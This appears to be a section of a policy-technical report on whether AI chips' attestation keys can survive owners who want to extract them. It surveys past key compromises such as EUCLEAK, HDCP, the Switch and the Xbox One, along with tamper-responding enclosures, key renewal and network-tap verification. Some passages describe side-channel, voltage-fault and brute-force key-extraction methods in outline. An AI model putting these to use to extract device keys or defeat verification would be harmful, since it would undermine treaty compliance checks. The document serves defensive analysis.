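The H100's main memory consists of stacks of chips inside the same package as the processor, so there is no memory socket where an attacker could insert an interposer. To tap the connections, an attacker would have to open the package and reach very fine, densely packed wires without stopping the chip from working. Such an invasive attack is far beyond the capability of the second-hand equipment used for TEE.fail. De Meulemeester and colleagues list highly integrated memory as one of two principled defences against memory attacks, along with the strong encryption that Intel,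 AMD and Arm have abandoned. They note that integrated memory is inflexible and limited in size, but AI chip designers already accept those limits for speed.

An attacker therefore cannot simply repeat WireTap or TEE.fail on an H100's own memory. But if a maker relied on the package to protect the data and left the memory unencrypted, an attacker who reached the wires could read the data directly, without needing a dictionary of ciphertexts.

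The location of the memory has little bearing on whether the device key stays secret. If the small processor that uses the key keeps its working data in its own circuits, an attacker with access to the memory bus would not see the key, wherever the memory was. The attacker could still try the voltage faults and side-channel attacks that work on closed packages, or look for firmware flaws like those in AMD's secure processor.

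The package also does not protect the host processor, whose memory is normally still in sockets. Verifiers who need the host's attestation to know what an H100 has been running therefore rely on the part of the server that is easiest to attack. Having the AI chip itself attest to what it has run would prevent attacks through the host, but the proof would then depend entirely on the chip's own key.

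## How long keys have lasted in products on the market

The history of products on the market gives some idea of how long secrets last in practice, because anyone with a motive can attack a product for as long as people use it. Laboratory researchers, by contrast, choose which device to attack and when to give up. The most useful cases are those in which the owner is the attacker. Much like the owner of an AI chip, a satellite viewer who wants free channels or a console owner who wants to play copied games has the device for years and can attack it unobserved.

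The table gives the first compromise that became public, either of a secret key or of the startup code that guards the keys. Someone may have succeeded earlier and kept quiet.

| Product | Release | First public compromise | Kind of failure | Did one break expose the whole line? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirecTV cards, first generation | 1994 | Mid-1990s (about 2 years) | Pirates extracted code and keys | Yes | New cards by post |
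| DVD copy protection | 1996 | 1999 (3 years) | Unprotected key in a software player, weak cipher | Yes | None for DVDs; new system for Blu-ray |
| HDCP 1 | 2000 | 2010 (10 years) | Master key published, origin unknown | Yes | New version for new devices |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 2010 (4 years) | Repeated signature nonce | Yes | Partial, through new firmware and later models |
| Nintendo Switch | 2017 | 2018 (13 months) | Error in permanent startup code | Yes | Corrected chips in new consoles |
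| Xbox One | 2013 | 2026 (12 years) | Voltage faults | Method yes, but repeated for each console | None for the attacked hardware |
| PlayStation 5 | 2020 | 2025 (5 years), alleged | Startup keys published, origin unclear | Apparently | New chips only |
| Intel SGX | 2015 | 2018 (3 years) | Processor flaw exposed attestation keys | Largely, because of group signatures | Updates and new attestation keys |
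| French bank cards | 1992 (nationwide) | 2000 (8 years) | Shared RSA key too short | Yes | Longer key in new cards |
| Infineon security chips (EUCLEAK) | About 2010 | 2024 (14 years) | Side-channel leak | Method yes, but repeated for each device | Corrected library for newer chips |

### Keys that devices share

Every DVD has to play on every player, so the players can't have entirely separate secrets. Each disc carried about 400 encrypted copies of its own key, one for each player key that the licensing body had issued. In 1999, programmers found an unprotected player key in a software player and published a program that could decrypt DVDs. The licensing body could have revoked that player key by leaving the copy encrypted with it off new discs. But the cipher was so weak that a cryptographer soon showed how to compute a disc's key without any player key, which made revocation pointless.

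HDCP, which encrypts video on its way to a screen, gave each device its own keys and still suffered a class break. Each device has a public list *v* of 40 zeros and ones, and 40 secret numbers that the licensing authority computed as

*secrets = M·v*,

where *M* is a secret table of 40 by 40 numbers, the same for all devices. To agree on a key, each device adds up those of its secrets that the other device's list selects, and both arrive at the same sum. But the secrets of one device also provide one equation for each row of *M*. A row has 40 unknowns, so someone with the secrets of about 40 suitable devices can solve for the whole table. Cryptographers pointed this out in 2001. In September 2010, *M* appeared anonymously on the internet, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. Whoever published it may have stolen it or computed it. With *M*, anyone can make keys for a device that never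 existed, as a thief with Nvidia's provisioner key could.

Pay-television companies broadcast the same signal to all subscribers, so a pirate who had extracted the secrets of one card could program many others. DirecTV, a US satellite company, responded by replacing its cards every few years. It could do this because a card cost a few dollars and the company could switch off subscribers who didn't install the new one. In January 2001 it also broadcast code that permanently disabled a large number of altered cards. The cards it introduced in 2002 have had no widely known public break.

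Verifying AI chips doesn't require shared secrets, since each chip can sign with its own random key. The DVD and pay-television failures are therefore weak evidence about device keys. HDCP is more relevant, because it shows that giving each device a different key isn't enough if the maker derives them all from one secret in a way that lets others work out that secret from the device keys.

### Game consoles

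Sony exposed its own PlayStation 3 signing key by repeating the nonce in its signatures. That key was never inside the console. New firmware could use new keys, but part of the startup code in consoles already sold kept accepting signatures made with the old one.

The Nintendo Switch contains an Nvidia chip, the Tegra X1. In April 2018, researchers disclosed an error in the chip's permanent startup code. In USB recovery mode, the chip copied as much data as the attached computer requested, which overwrote part of the chip's memory and let the computer run its own program on the chip before the chip had blocked access to its secrets. Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million consoles by the time of the disclosure. It corrected the error in new units within months but could not repair the old ones, which are still vulnerable in 2026.

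Microsoft's Xbox One lasted far longer. According to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), Gaasedelen broke it with two precisely timed voltage drops. The first made the chip skip setting up its memory protection. The second disturbed a copying operation, so the chip jumped to data he controlled. He could then run unsigned code at every level and reach the security processor, which let him decrypt games and firmware. The attack exploits permanent code, which Microsoft can't patch.

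The console had been on sale since November 2013. Its designers had expected attacks by owners, and Gaasedelen had to build new tools because he could not see what the chip was doing. But Microsoft had also given hobbyists less reason to try. Since 2016, an official developer mode has let owners run their own programs, and many of the games are available for PCs, where copying is easier. The twelve years the console lasted are evidence of both good design and little demand for a way to break it, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

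The PlayStation 5's startup keys were published online at the end of 2025, according to Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped*. But Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* calls the leak alleged and relies on a blog called The Cybersec Guru. HotHardware's *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak* quotes the same blog, so it adds little confirmation. The keys are fixed in the chip, so Sony could change them only in consoles it hasn't made yet.

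HotHardware considers the console essentially cracked, while Notebookcheck reports that no immediate jailbreak follows. Notebookcheck's account fits better because the key is a decryption key. It lets hackers read the startup code and search it for errors, but to run altered code they still need Sony's signing key or a flaw in the signature check. An attacker with a device key would not need this second step, because the key itself produces the signature that the verifier accepts.

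### Intel SGX and bank cards

Of the products in the table, SGX has the attestation most similar to an AI chip's. It appeared in 2015, and within three years researchers published Foreshadow, an attack that could read any SGX memory, including the attestation key. At the time, SGX protected its users' privacy with group signatures, which let a verifier tell that some genuine processor in a large group had signed, but not which one. A single stolen key therefore cast doubt on every signature from the group.

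Intel recovered by issuing updates and new keys, but these took time to reach verifiers. Unmitigated Risk, a practitioner's security blog, notes that in 2022 vulnerable machines still counted as trusted months after researchers published the flaws. The 2025 attacks on the memory bus then broke SGX's attestation again.

In March 2026, Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted SGX's Global Wrapping Key from Gemini Lake, a low-power consumer chip. This key encrypts a secret stored in the chip's fuses, and an update can't change either one. Unmitigated Risk points out that nobody has shown the same attack on current server processors. Gemini Lake went on sale at the end of 2017, so as far as is publicly known, its root secrets lasted eight years, even though other attacks on SGX appeared much sooner.

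French banks had issued chip cards nationwide by 1992, and the cards relied on one RSA key of about 320 bits. The engineer Serge Humpich factored this key in the late 1990s, and its factors became public in 2000. Anyone could then make a card that some offline terminals accepted. The banks moved to a longer key as they replaced their cards.

Bank cards usually expire after three to five years, and more than ten billion chip cards are in circulation. Each card has its own keys. The bank can check a transaction online, compare it with the customer's habits, and block the card. The card networks publish expiry dates for their own keys and retire shorter keys as computers get faster. The system has therefore lasted for decades without needing any single card to last that long.

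This works partly because the bank and its customer usually both want the card's key to stay secret. A customer who copied his own card's key would mostly be able to spend his own money, whereas an AI chip's owner gains from copying his own key. Replacing a card also costs the bank very little, but a regulator that renewed a fused device key by replacing the chip would make the owner scrap a processor that cost around $30,000.

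### EUCLEAK

Infineon makes security chips for login tokens, TPMs, bank cards and identity documents. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025) describes a flaw in the cryptographic library that Infineon supplied with these chips, and reports that it was present in four chip families and went through some 80 certifications over 14 years.

The flaw was in a small part of ECDSA. To compute *s = k⁻¹(h + r·d)*, the chip needs *k⁻¹*, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by the signature nonce *k*, counting only remainders after division by *n*. Infineon's library found it with the extended Euclidean algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders. With *n* = 23 and *k* = 5, the divisions are:

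23 = 4 × 5 + 3

5 = 1 × 3 + 2

3 = 1 × 2 + 1

2 = 2 × 1 + 0

The quotients are 4, 1, 1 and 2. A nonce of 12 would have given 1, 1 and 11. Anyone who knows all the quotients can calculate the nonce. On Infineon's chips, the time each division took depended on the lengths of the numbers, and Roche could distinguish the individual steps by measuring the chip's electromagnetic radiation. The timings revealed the quotients only approximately, but that was enough to reconstruct the nonce.

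As a defence, Infineon's library multiplied the nonce *k* by a random mask *m*, inverted the product *k′ = k·m mod n*, and then removed the mask. An attacker who watched the divisions therefore learned *k′* rather than *k*. But the mask was only 32 bits long, so the attacker could try all 4.3 billion or so possible values, compute the nonce and private key each one implied, and check the result against the public key. At a million tries per second, this would take at most 72 minutes. A mask as long as the key would have made the search infeasible. Roche recommends either a mask of that length or an inversion method that always takes the same time.

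An attacker has to open the token, reach the chip's package with a probe and record signals for a few minutes. The computing takes between an hour and a day. The equipment cost about $11,000, according to press coverage. Finding the flaw took much longer. Roche's project began in 2022, and a first, more general attack failed. The project succeeded only after he had fully reconstructed how the library worked.

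Repeating the attack was easier. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how a team at the security company NCC Group reproduced it in two weeks with partly homemade equipment.

### Recovery from EUCLEAK

Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) covers its YubiKey tokens and YubiHSM 2 security module, including the versions sold as FIPS products. Yubico had already replaced Infineon's library with its own in tokens shipped from May 2024. Older tokens keep the flaw for life, because Yubico doesn't allow firmware updates, which can introduce new weaknesses. Yubico rated the risk as moderate and started no replacement programme. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reported that Yubico was refusing customers' requests to exchange their tokens.

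Yubico's main advice is to keep hold of the token and to cancel it promptly if it is lost. This is sensible for an employee whose token a thief might take temporarily, but useless if the attacker is the owner. The advisory also warns that a stolen attestation key would let someone build a counterfeit token that passes as genuine.

Other makers used the same library. Swissbit confirmed in *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) that its iShield Key 1 was vulnerable. But Secorvo (2024), a German security consultancy, noted in November that most potentially affected makers had not said whether their products were vulnerable. Infineon had made no public statement by March 2025, according to Roche. Kondziela says Infineon patched the flaw quickly, and Roche lists corrected libraries for three of the four chip families, but none for the oldest, which accounts for 41 of the 77 certification reports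 he counted.

### What a certificate covers

Under Common Criteria, the maker writes down what the product should protect and against whom. A licensed laboratory then studies the design and tests samples, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work. The EAL number describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. A separate rating from 1 to 5, called AVA_VAN, describes how strong an attacker the product withstood, and Infineon's chips had the top rating.

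For smart cards and similar chips, evaluators award points to each attack according to the time, skill, inside knowledge, samples and equipment it requires. A chip earns the top rating if none of the attacks they find scores below 31. Two features of this system matter for AI chips:

- The evaluators add up the effort of finding an attack and the effort of repeating it. An attack that is very hard to discover but easy to repeat can still score well. An owner with 10,000 chips pays for the discovery only once.
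- The traditional scale has one category for everything that takes longer than a month, apart from attacks too slow to be of any practical use. A year is too slow for someone who has stolen a bank card, but not for someone who owns an AI chip.

Under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules, laboratories check that a module's algorithms give correct answers, that it controls access to its keys, and, at the higher levels, that it detects physical intrusion and erases its secrets. FIPS 140-2, the version under which most older modules have certificates, did not require resistance to side-channel attacks; makers only had to document any such defence they claimed. A module could therefore meet the standard and still leak its key to a probe, as the FIPS versions of Yubico's products did.

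Certificates under both schemes now generally last five years. They apply to a particular version, used as its documentation prescribes. A chip keeps working after its certificate expires. If a data centre buys a chip four years after its evaluation and runs it for six, the evaluation will be ten years old by the end. A new certificate doesn't necessarily mean the maker has fixed an old flaw. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with corrected software. Roche's slides also list nine new certificates, all with the top AVA_VAN rating, and mark each "Vulnerable ECC Library". The slides don't explain whether those certificates cover use of the faulty functions.

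Even so, it is remarkable that 77 reports missed the leak. The reports were far from independent. When a maker changes a product slightly, evaluators commonly build on earlier results, so later evaluations can miss what the first laboratory overlooked. ROCA drew attention to Infineon's library in 2017, but nobody published the ECDSA flaw for another seven years.

In September 2024, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) stated in a notice attached to a certificate that the certificate was neither an endorsement of the product nor a warranty (BSI, 2024). A certificate is good evidence that a competent laboratory looked for known attacks within a limited time. It can't cover methods that nobody has invented, and it includes no estimate of how long the key will stay secret.

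### Do short product cycles protect keys?

O'Gara and colleagues hope that planned obsolescence will keep interrupting attackers, but that depends on makers fixing old flaws in each new generation of chips. They also suggest varying the design from chip to chip, for instance by building important parts in circuitry that the maker can reconfigure, so that one attack works against only a fraction of chips.

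A new generation helps when it fixes the right flaw, as corrected Switch consoles did, but the old chips stay in use. If a maker sells a design for two years and each chip runs for three, the last chip retires five years after the launch. If each chip runs for six, the last retires after eight. Of the ten products in the table, five suffered a public compromise within five years, and the PlayStation 5's alleged leak came just after. Even if owners retired every chip three years after the design's launch, four of the five compromises would have happened before then.

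The condition that makers patch old vulnerabilities is harder to meet, because they can only patch the ones they know about. EUCLEAK went unnoticed for fourteen years, which would be seven generations of AI chips. It survived a move from 90-nanometre to 28-nanometre chips and a change of processor design because the maker carried its cryptographic library over to the new products. Unmitigated Risk gives two examples from AMD. Sinkclose is a flaw in processors going back to 2006, and StackWarp, published in 2026, affects every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5. Neither attack reveals a device key by itself, but both show how long a weakness can persist across a maker's processors.

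When researchers publish an attack method, the next generation of products becomes more secure. A state that wants to cheat on a treaty has no reason to publish its method, so it may never have to find another. The argument of O'Gara and colleagues is therefore strongest against attackers who publish, who are the least dangerous to a treaty.

Fixing one flaw can also leave others. The error in the Switch's startup code affected several generations of Tegra chips. Nvidia had removed it by the Tegra X2, but the X2 still had the hidden loader that voltage faults could switch on. Attackers also already knew how Nvidia's startup code was organised, so they didn't have to start from nothing. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks are getting easier, because the microscopes and ion beams needed to examine chips are becoming cheaper and machine learning is improving side-channel analysis.

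Design diversity has a similar problem, because different products from Yubico, Swissbit and others contained the same library. For diversity to help, the chips would need separately written cryptographic code and separately designed security modules, which would cost more and leave fewer experts to review each design.

Old chips also stay in products longer than their makers might like. Roche notes in an earlier talk, also titled *EUCLEAK*, that the NXP chips he attacked in Google's Titan token in 2021 were last certified in 2015. A verifier can address this by announcing when it will stop accepting signatures from each generation of chips. The date would have to be early enough to help, and owners of expensive, working chips would press for a later one.

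### Why the record may mislead

The dates in the table are the latest possible dates for the first compromise, so the table tends to overstate how long keys last. Intelligence agencies don't announce which keys they have, and criminals who sell pirate cards don't want the original manufacturer to learn their methods. Nobody can rule out, for example, that someone exploited EUCLEAK in 2015.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because people remember the products that failed and the table lists only failures. Ten failures among several hundred comparable products would be much less alarming than ten out of ten. Without a complete list of comparable products, we can't use the table to estimate the yearly risk of a class break, which a survival calculation needs.

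A key may also stay secret because nobody has tried hard to extract it. Bank fraudsters have usually found it easier to use stolen card numbers online than to extract a key from a chip. The H100's device key currently protects mostly commercial attestations, and a smuggler has no reason to steal it while no export rule depends on it. The lack of a published theft since 2022 is therefore poor evidence of whether the key would stay secret if a treaty gave owners a strong motive to extract it.

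Most of the attackers in the table were hobbyists, academics or pirates. They had much less money than a state, but some had other advantages. Millions of people own a games console, and those who attack consoles share their findings freely and can become famous if they succeed. Few people have an H100 they are willing to destroy in experiments. A state could buy hundreds of H100s, hire specialists and demand help from companies in its territory, but it would have to keep the project secret, which would make it harder to learn from outsiders.

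Only three of the ten cases clearly involved physical attacks on the chip: the pay-television cards, the Xbox One and EUCLEAK. Most of the others came from software errors, weak mathematics or the maker's own mistakes, and the origins of the HDCP and PlayStation 5 keys are unclear. These differences matter when deciding which protections to spend money on, because a shield against probes would not have protected the PlayStation 3 or the French bank cards. But a forged report misleads the verifier just as much whether the owner obtained the key with a laser or from a careless employee.

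## Designs that guard the key, renew it or do without it

Designers who expect the owner to attack the chip can put the key in an enclosure that detects intruders, replace the key so often that a stolen copy soon loses its value, or make the checks depend little on secrets in the owner's possession. Only the first approach has been built and tested extensively against physical attack, and mostly for devices much smaller and cooler than an AI server.

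### Enclosures that erase the key

Banks have long used security modules that erase their keys when somebody breaks in, a response called zeroization. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes the enclosure of one such module, a plug-in card from IBM. A flexible plastic envelope surrounds the circuit board, and a hard resin covers the envelope. Conductive tracks wind back and forth on four layers of the plastic, at most 0.3 mm apart on the most sensitive layer. A circuit inside constantly measures the tracks' resistance. If a drill cuts a track, the resistance changes and the module erases its keys.

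The circuit has to work even when the module is unplugged, so it needs a battery, and the keys are lost if the battery runs out. Vibration or extreme temperatures in transit can set off a false alarm, so makers typically send these modules by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM specifies an operating range of only 10 to 35 °C for this module.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) count four devices on the market with the highest physical rating under FIPS 140. Nobody has publicly broken any of them. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably get through the best current enclosures, but find the cost per device hard to estimate.

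An enclosure also has no effect on attacks that bypass it. In 2001, two Cambridge researchers extracted keys from an older IBM module by exploiting its software commands, without touching the mesh. A chip with biased nonces would leak its key through its signatures, whatever enclosure it had.

### A key made from the cover

Immler and colleagues wanted to eliminate the battery. Their design surrounds the circuit with a cover that serves as a physical unclonable function (PUF), so the module can rebuild its key only while the cover is intact. Their first version, an envelope published in 2018 as B-TREPID, required a custom manufacturing process, but ordinary makers of flexible circuit boards can produce the 2019 version.

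The cover contains a fine mesh of electrodes. Small manufacturing differences give each pair of electrodes a slightly different capacitance, which is its ability to store charge. When the module starts, it does the following:

1. A circuit under the cover checks for cut or short-circuited electrodes.
2. It measures 128 differences in capacitance and rounds each to one of about 40 levels.
3. It corrects small errors and computes a key from the results.
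4. The key decrypts the module's stored secrets. The circuit then monitors the cover for as long as the module is running.

Someone who opens the module while it is switched off finds only encrypted secrets. An AI chip could also store its device key encrypted, but the H100 would need a new design because its key is already in the fuses.

The researchers measured 115 covers and drilled into several with bits of about 0.3 mm. The first check would have caught every hole, so they switched it off to test the effect on the key. Each hole changed at least 23 of the 128 values, and one changed 47. Each value contributes about 3.5 bits of uncertainty, so the attacker loses at least 80 bits of the key. Trying all 2⁸⁰ possibilities at a billion guesses a second would take about 38 million years. The actual margin depends partly on the error correction, which can't distinguish damage from noise and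 would repair a little of both.

A false alarm in this design locks out an honest owner, because the module can't rebuild its key if noise changes too many values. Rounding to more levels yields a longer key but makes such errors more common. In the tests, the covers reproduced their values very reliably with 16 levels, but noise had a clear effect with 32. The design with about 40 levels averages ten measurements to compensate.

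The 80-bit figure assumes the attacker makes a hole of 0.3 mm or more and doesn't repair the electrodes he cuts. A 0.2 mm hole would still cut at least one electrode, but a 0.1 mm hole might miss them all. Petrie and Aarne raise two further problems with keys of this kind. Rebuilding the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop a quick attack on a running module unless other sensors react first. A probe or laser could also read the rebuilt key as it moves through the module's wires and registers.

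### Detecting intruders by radio

A mesh is difficult to wrap around a whole server and impossible to reseal after a repair. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses radio waves instead. Two antennas inside a metal case measure how signals between 2 and 9 gigahertz travel from one to the other. The signals bounce off everything in the case, so any new object changes the measurement. If the measurement differs too much from a stored reference, the system raises an alarm and the server erases its secrets.

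A robot tested the system by lowering metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty box, the radio detected needles only 0.1 mm thick once they were 16 mm deep. Detection was harder in a working server, because its fans move and its parts expand as they warm up. To account for this, Staat and colleagues first recorded 300 normal measurements and discarded the 30 percent of frequencies that varied most. They then ran the server for ten days, switching the processor load between zero and full about every three hours, while the robot repeatedly inserted a 1 mm needle to a depth of 40 mm. The system could distinguish the needle from normal operation nearly all the time, but at a few moments the measurements with and without the needle overlapped, and it could not have detected the needle.

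The ten-day test covered only 117 of the 170 holes through which a needle could enter, because the antennas hardly reached most of the others. Waves are also weak close to the walls, and the server's main circuit board is near the bottom of the case, so an attacker could probably approach its underside unnoticed. More antennas would help cover the remaining holes, but Staat and colleagues think protecting the underside of the board would require a redesign.

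Ten days is a short test for a system that erases keys. A server that has no false alarms in ten days could still average as many as one every three or four days (at the usual 95 percent confidence). Even one false alarm per server per year would be a nuisance for an owner with 10,000 AI chips in 1,250 servers, who would lose the keys of eight chips three or four times a day. A less sensitive system would have fewer false alarms but miss more needles.

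Like the mesh, the radio system needs a battery, and Staat and colleagues say it must treat any loss of power as a break-in. They see it as an advantage that a technician can open the case and then record a new reference. That is useful with an honest technician, but if the suspected cheat can record the new reference himself, he can open the case, install a probe, and have the system accept the probe as normal.

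Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), a team that partly overlaps with the earlier one, acknowledge in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* that attackers may manipulate the radio signals. They also name noise and the rules on using such a wide range of frequencies as problems. They add a surface whose reflections the system can change, and report that this improves both security and sensitivity.

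### Heat and repairs in an AI server

Petrie and Aarne apply these ideas to AI chips in the flexHEG proposal. A small "guarantee processor" checks whether the AI chip's work complies with the rules and signs the result, and a secure enclosure protects both the processor and the chip. In the version they favour, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through a component called the interlock, so the guarantee processor doesn't have to rely on the chip's reports about itself.

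An enclosure makes cooling difficult, because one of Nvidia's B200 chips gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. If the enclosure runs between the chip and its cooler, it has to be thin and conduct heat very well. If the cooler is inside as well, the heat still has to leave the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a probe, or using a closed loop of liquid that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall. They do not report tests of either.

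Repairs may be the more expensive problem. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, often because of faulty hardware. If one interruption in ten required somebody to open an enclosure, there would be about 315 openings a year. With eight chips per enclosure, technicians would open roughly one enclosure in six each year. With 72 chips, as in a large Nvidia rack, they would open each enclosure about 1.4 times a year on average.

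The owner could instead install spare chips and leave the broken ones in place. This is easier in Nvidia's racks, where every chip connects to central switches, than in Google's systems, where chips pass data to their neighbours and one failure disrupts the routes. Smaller enclosures need to be opened less often, but they have to fit each chip design more closely, so they take longer to develop.

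### Tamper-evident and tamper-responding enclosures

A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it, while a tamper-responding enclosure acts when somebody tries to. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking how an owner has used their chips, provided the owner needs to hide any cheating. They want tamper response for promises about future use, because an owner who openly leaves a treaty doesn't care what an inspector finds.

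The choice also depends on whether an inspector will ever see the enclosure again, and on how many chips the owner has to tamper with:

| Rule | Tamper-evident enclosure | Tamper-responding enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on computing | Sufficient with regular inspections, if the verifier rejects earlier reports from any opened enclosure | Needed without inspections |
| Location checks | Little use for a smuggled chip, which the inspector never sees | Erases the key before the owner can copy it |
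| Limits on linked chips | Weak, because the owner needs to open only a few | Erases the identity keys that a bridge would need |
| Licences and off-switches | Not sufficient against open cheating | Has to disable the chip |

If an off-switch stores no secret, erasing keys would not enforce it, so the enclosure would have to destroy the chip's ability to compute. Petrie and Aarne suggest a surge from charged capacitors, antifuses spread throughout the chip, or a small amount of a material that burns at high temperature. A false alarm would then destroy the owner's $30,000 processor instead of just erasing a key.

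They also consider making the chip depend on firmware that only the enclosure's key can decrypt, so that breaking the enclosure would leave the owner with a useless chip. But this design would be open to a class break however good the enclosures were, because an owner who obtained the decrypted firmware once, perhaps from an employee of the maker, could use it to run all of his chips.

Petrie and Aarne think 2 to 10 person-years of work could adapt existing tamper-evident methods to data centres, and aim for a version within one to three years. They leave enclosures that could withstand a state's open attack to a separate project.

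### Keys that change with time or firmware

If the verifier can't prevent every theft, it can try to limit how long a stolen key is useful. Suppose an AI chip generates a new attestation key every day and signs one report an hour. An attack that needs 40,000 signatures under one key would get only 24. The chip uses its device key once a day, to sign a certificate for the new attestation key. That adds up to 1,825 signatures in five years, fewer than the 6,000 needed to extract a key from Google's Titan token. This limit holds only if the owner can't force the chip to issue extra certificates, for instance by resetting it.

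Keys can also change with the firmware. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, starts with a secret that only the chip's first piece of code can read. Before that code starts the next piece of firmware, it computes

*c = H(secret, hash of firmware)*,

where *H* is a one-way function. It passes on *c* and blocks access to the secret until the next reset. Later pieces of firmware repeat the process, and the chip derives its attestation key from the result. Caliptra, an open security-module design that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, uses this method.

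As with AMD's versioned keys, an owner who reads *c* through a flaw in one version of the firmware can't compute the attestation key for the next version, so verifiers can recover by rejecting the flawed one. If the flaw is in the first piece of code, or the owner gets the secret from the fuses, he can compute *c* for every version. The researchers who attacked AMD's server processors with voltage faults could do the same.

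Revocation covers thefts that somebody has noticed. To limit undetected thefts, the verifier could issue certificates that expire after, say, six months, so that a thief loses access unless he can renew. The difficulty is deciding what a chip must do to qualify for renewal.

### Why a copied root secret defeats renewal

Suppose an owner has copied everything secret in a chip, and the verifier now wants to give that chip a new key over the internet. The verifier has several ways to try:

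- It can ask the chip to derive a new key from the root secret. The owner performs the same calculation on his server.
- It can ask the chip to generate a random key and sign it with the old one. The owner generates his own and signs that.
- It can send the chip a new secret, encrypted with the chip's public key. The owner decrypts it.

A copy with all of the chip's secrets can pass any check that relies only on those secrets. If the thief is an outsider, the verifier might notice two requests to renew the same identity, one from the thief and one from the owner. But if the owner is the thief, they can keep the real chip from sending a request, so that the verifier receives only the copy's.

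The key-refresh schemes from cryptographic theory have this problem too, because they protect a key that leaks a little in each period but not one that somebody has copied in full.

To regain trust, somebody has to deal with the physical chip. A trusted re-enrolment would need at least these steps:

1. An inspector identifies the chip by something other than its old key, such as its physical markings and its ability to do work that only such a chip can do at that speed.
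2. The inspector checks the firmware and looks for added components on the circuit board.
3. The chip generates a new key from fresh random numbers, independently of its old secret.
4. The inspector reads the new public key over a direct connection, so that the owner can't substitute one of his own.
5. The verifier stops accepting the old identity, and the inspector seals the chip before the owner is alone with it again.

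An H100 fails at the third step because it has nowhere to store a new device key. Caliptra comes closer, since it has spare fuses for adding random bits after the chip leaves the factory. The chip combines these bits with its original secret to produce a second identity, which someone who copied only the original secret cannot compute. However, the first identity signs the certificate for the second, so the thief could sign a certificate for a false second identity, and a remote verifier who relies on that signature would accept it. An inspector therefore has to record the real second identity on site. The owner also must not choose the added bits, because he would then know them.

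At 15 minutes per chip, re-enrolling 10,000 chips would take 2,500 hours, or about four months for four inspectors. Doing this twice a year would be affordable compared with the chips' $300 million value. But re-enrolling protects the new key only against attacks that take longer than the seal holds or longer than the six months until the next visit.

### Replaceable modules

An easier way to renew a permanent key is to put it in a part that costs little to replace. Petrie and Aarne point out that many new servers have their management and security functions on a plug-in module, which an operator can exchange without replacing the main board. They also consider the network card, which some cloud companies already replace with their own. At an assumed price of $500 per module, replacing the module in each of 1,250 servers every year would cost $625,000, about 0.2 percent of the price of the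 AI chips.

The module's key would then need to stay secret for one year instead of five, and each new module could include defences against the previous year's attacks. The owner would also have less time to develop an attack on each design, although he could keep a module by falsely claiming to have lost it.

The weak point is the connection between the module and the AI chip. The management module isn't on the chip's data path, so an owner could feed it false readings without stealing its key. The network card is on that path and has access to what the server sends to other servers. A module that also has to encrypt this traffic needs much more computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the data on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take the equivalent of about 3 percent of the chip's computing power, and encrypting its memory traffic would take about 11 percent.

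In their scheme, each sender saves work by using one session key for all its recipients. An owner who breaks into one module therefore gets the session key of every sender that module receives messages from, and can read or forge those senders' messages. If each sender occasionally signed with its own private key, the forgeries would be detectable, but the owner could still read the traffic.

Petrie and Aarne also want to be able to change the rules a module enforces. The module would accept new software only if enough of the named parties had signed it, for instance five out of seven governments. To force owners to install updates, the module would need a regularly renewed licence that names the oldest acceptable software version. If licences last three months, an owner can put off a security fix for up to three months.

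### Cross-checks that need fewer secrets

A verifier can also collect evidence outside the AI chip. Baker and colleagues think this is probably the best way to make existing, insecure chips verifiable, though they say engineers still have to develop tamper-proof server enclosures and suitable network taps, among other things. Cankaya's system of network taps, designed for two rival states, relies least on a secret in the owner's possession.

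The operator's servers sit inside a boundary, and only monitored cables cross it. When data passes through one of these cables, the check works as follows:

1. A glass splitter with no electronics copies the light to a network tap that the verifier trusts.
2. The tap computes hashes of the data, signs them and sends them to the verifier. The data itself stays in the building.
3. Another splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator computes the same hashes, so the tap can't smuggle out business secrets without his noticing.
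4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to put the matching data into an isolated set of computers in the same building.
5. Computers trusted by each side re-run the work. If the results differ, the two sides investigate.

The tap still has a signing key that the owner of the building might steal, but he has far less opportunity than with his own AI chip. Cankaya would have the taps and their cables watched continuously, so the owner would have at most a few unobserved minutes, rather than five years. The verifier can also replace the tap, because it's a simple device and doesn't belong to the owner.

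Stealing the key would also achieve less. To hide a forbidden training run, the owner still has to stop the tap's true hashes from reaching the verifier and insert false ones on a cable that somebody is watching. If a second tap from another manufacturer monitors the same traffic, he has to defeat that one too. The false hashes also have to match innocent data that both sides can reproduce, so he has to do the innocent work somewhere, which uses some of the computing he was trying to hide.

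| Remaining key | Who holds it | What a thief would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key in a network tap | Verifier, in the operator's building under guard | Replace the true hashes on a monitored cable and fool any second tap |
| Keys that approve software for the re-run | Each side, in its own territory | Obtain the other side's approval too, and make both sides' computers agree |
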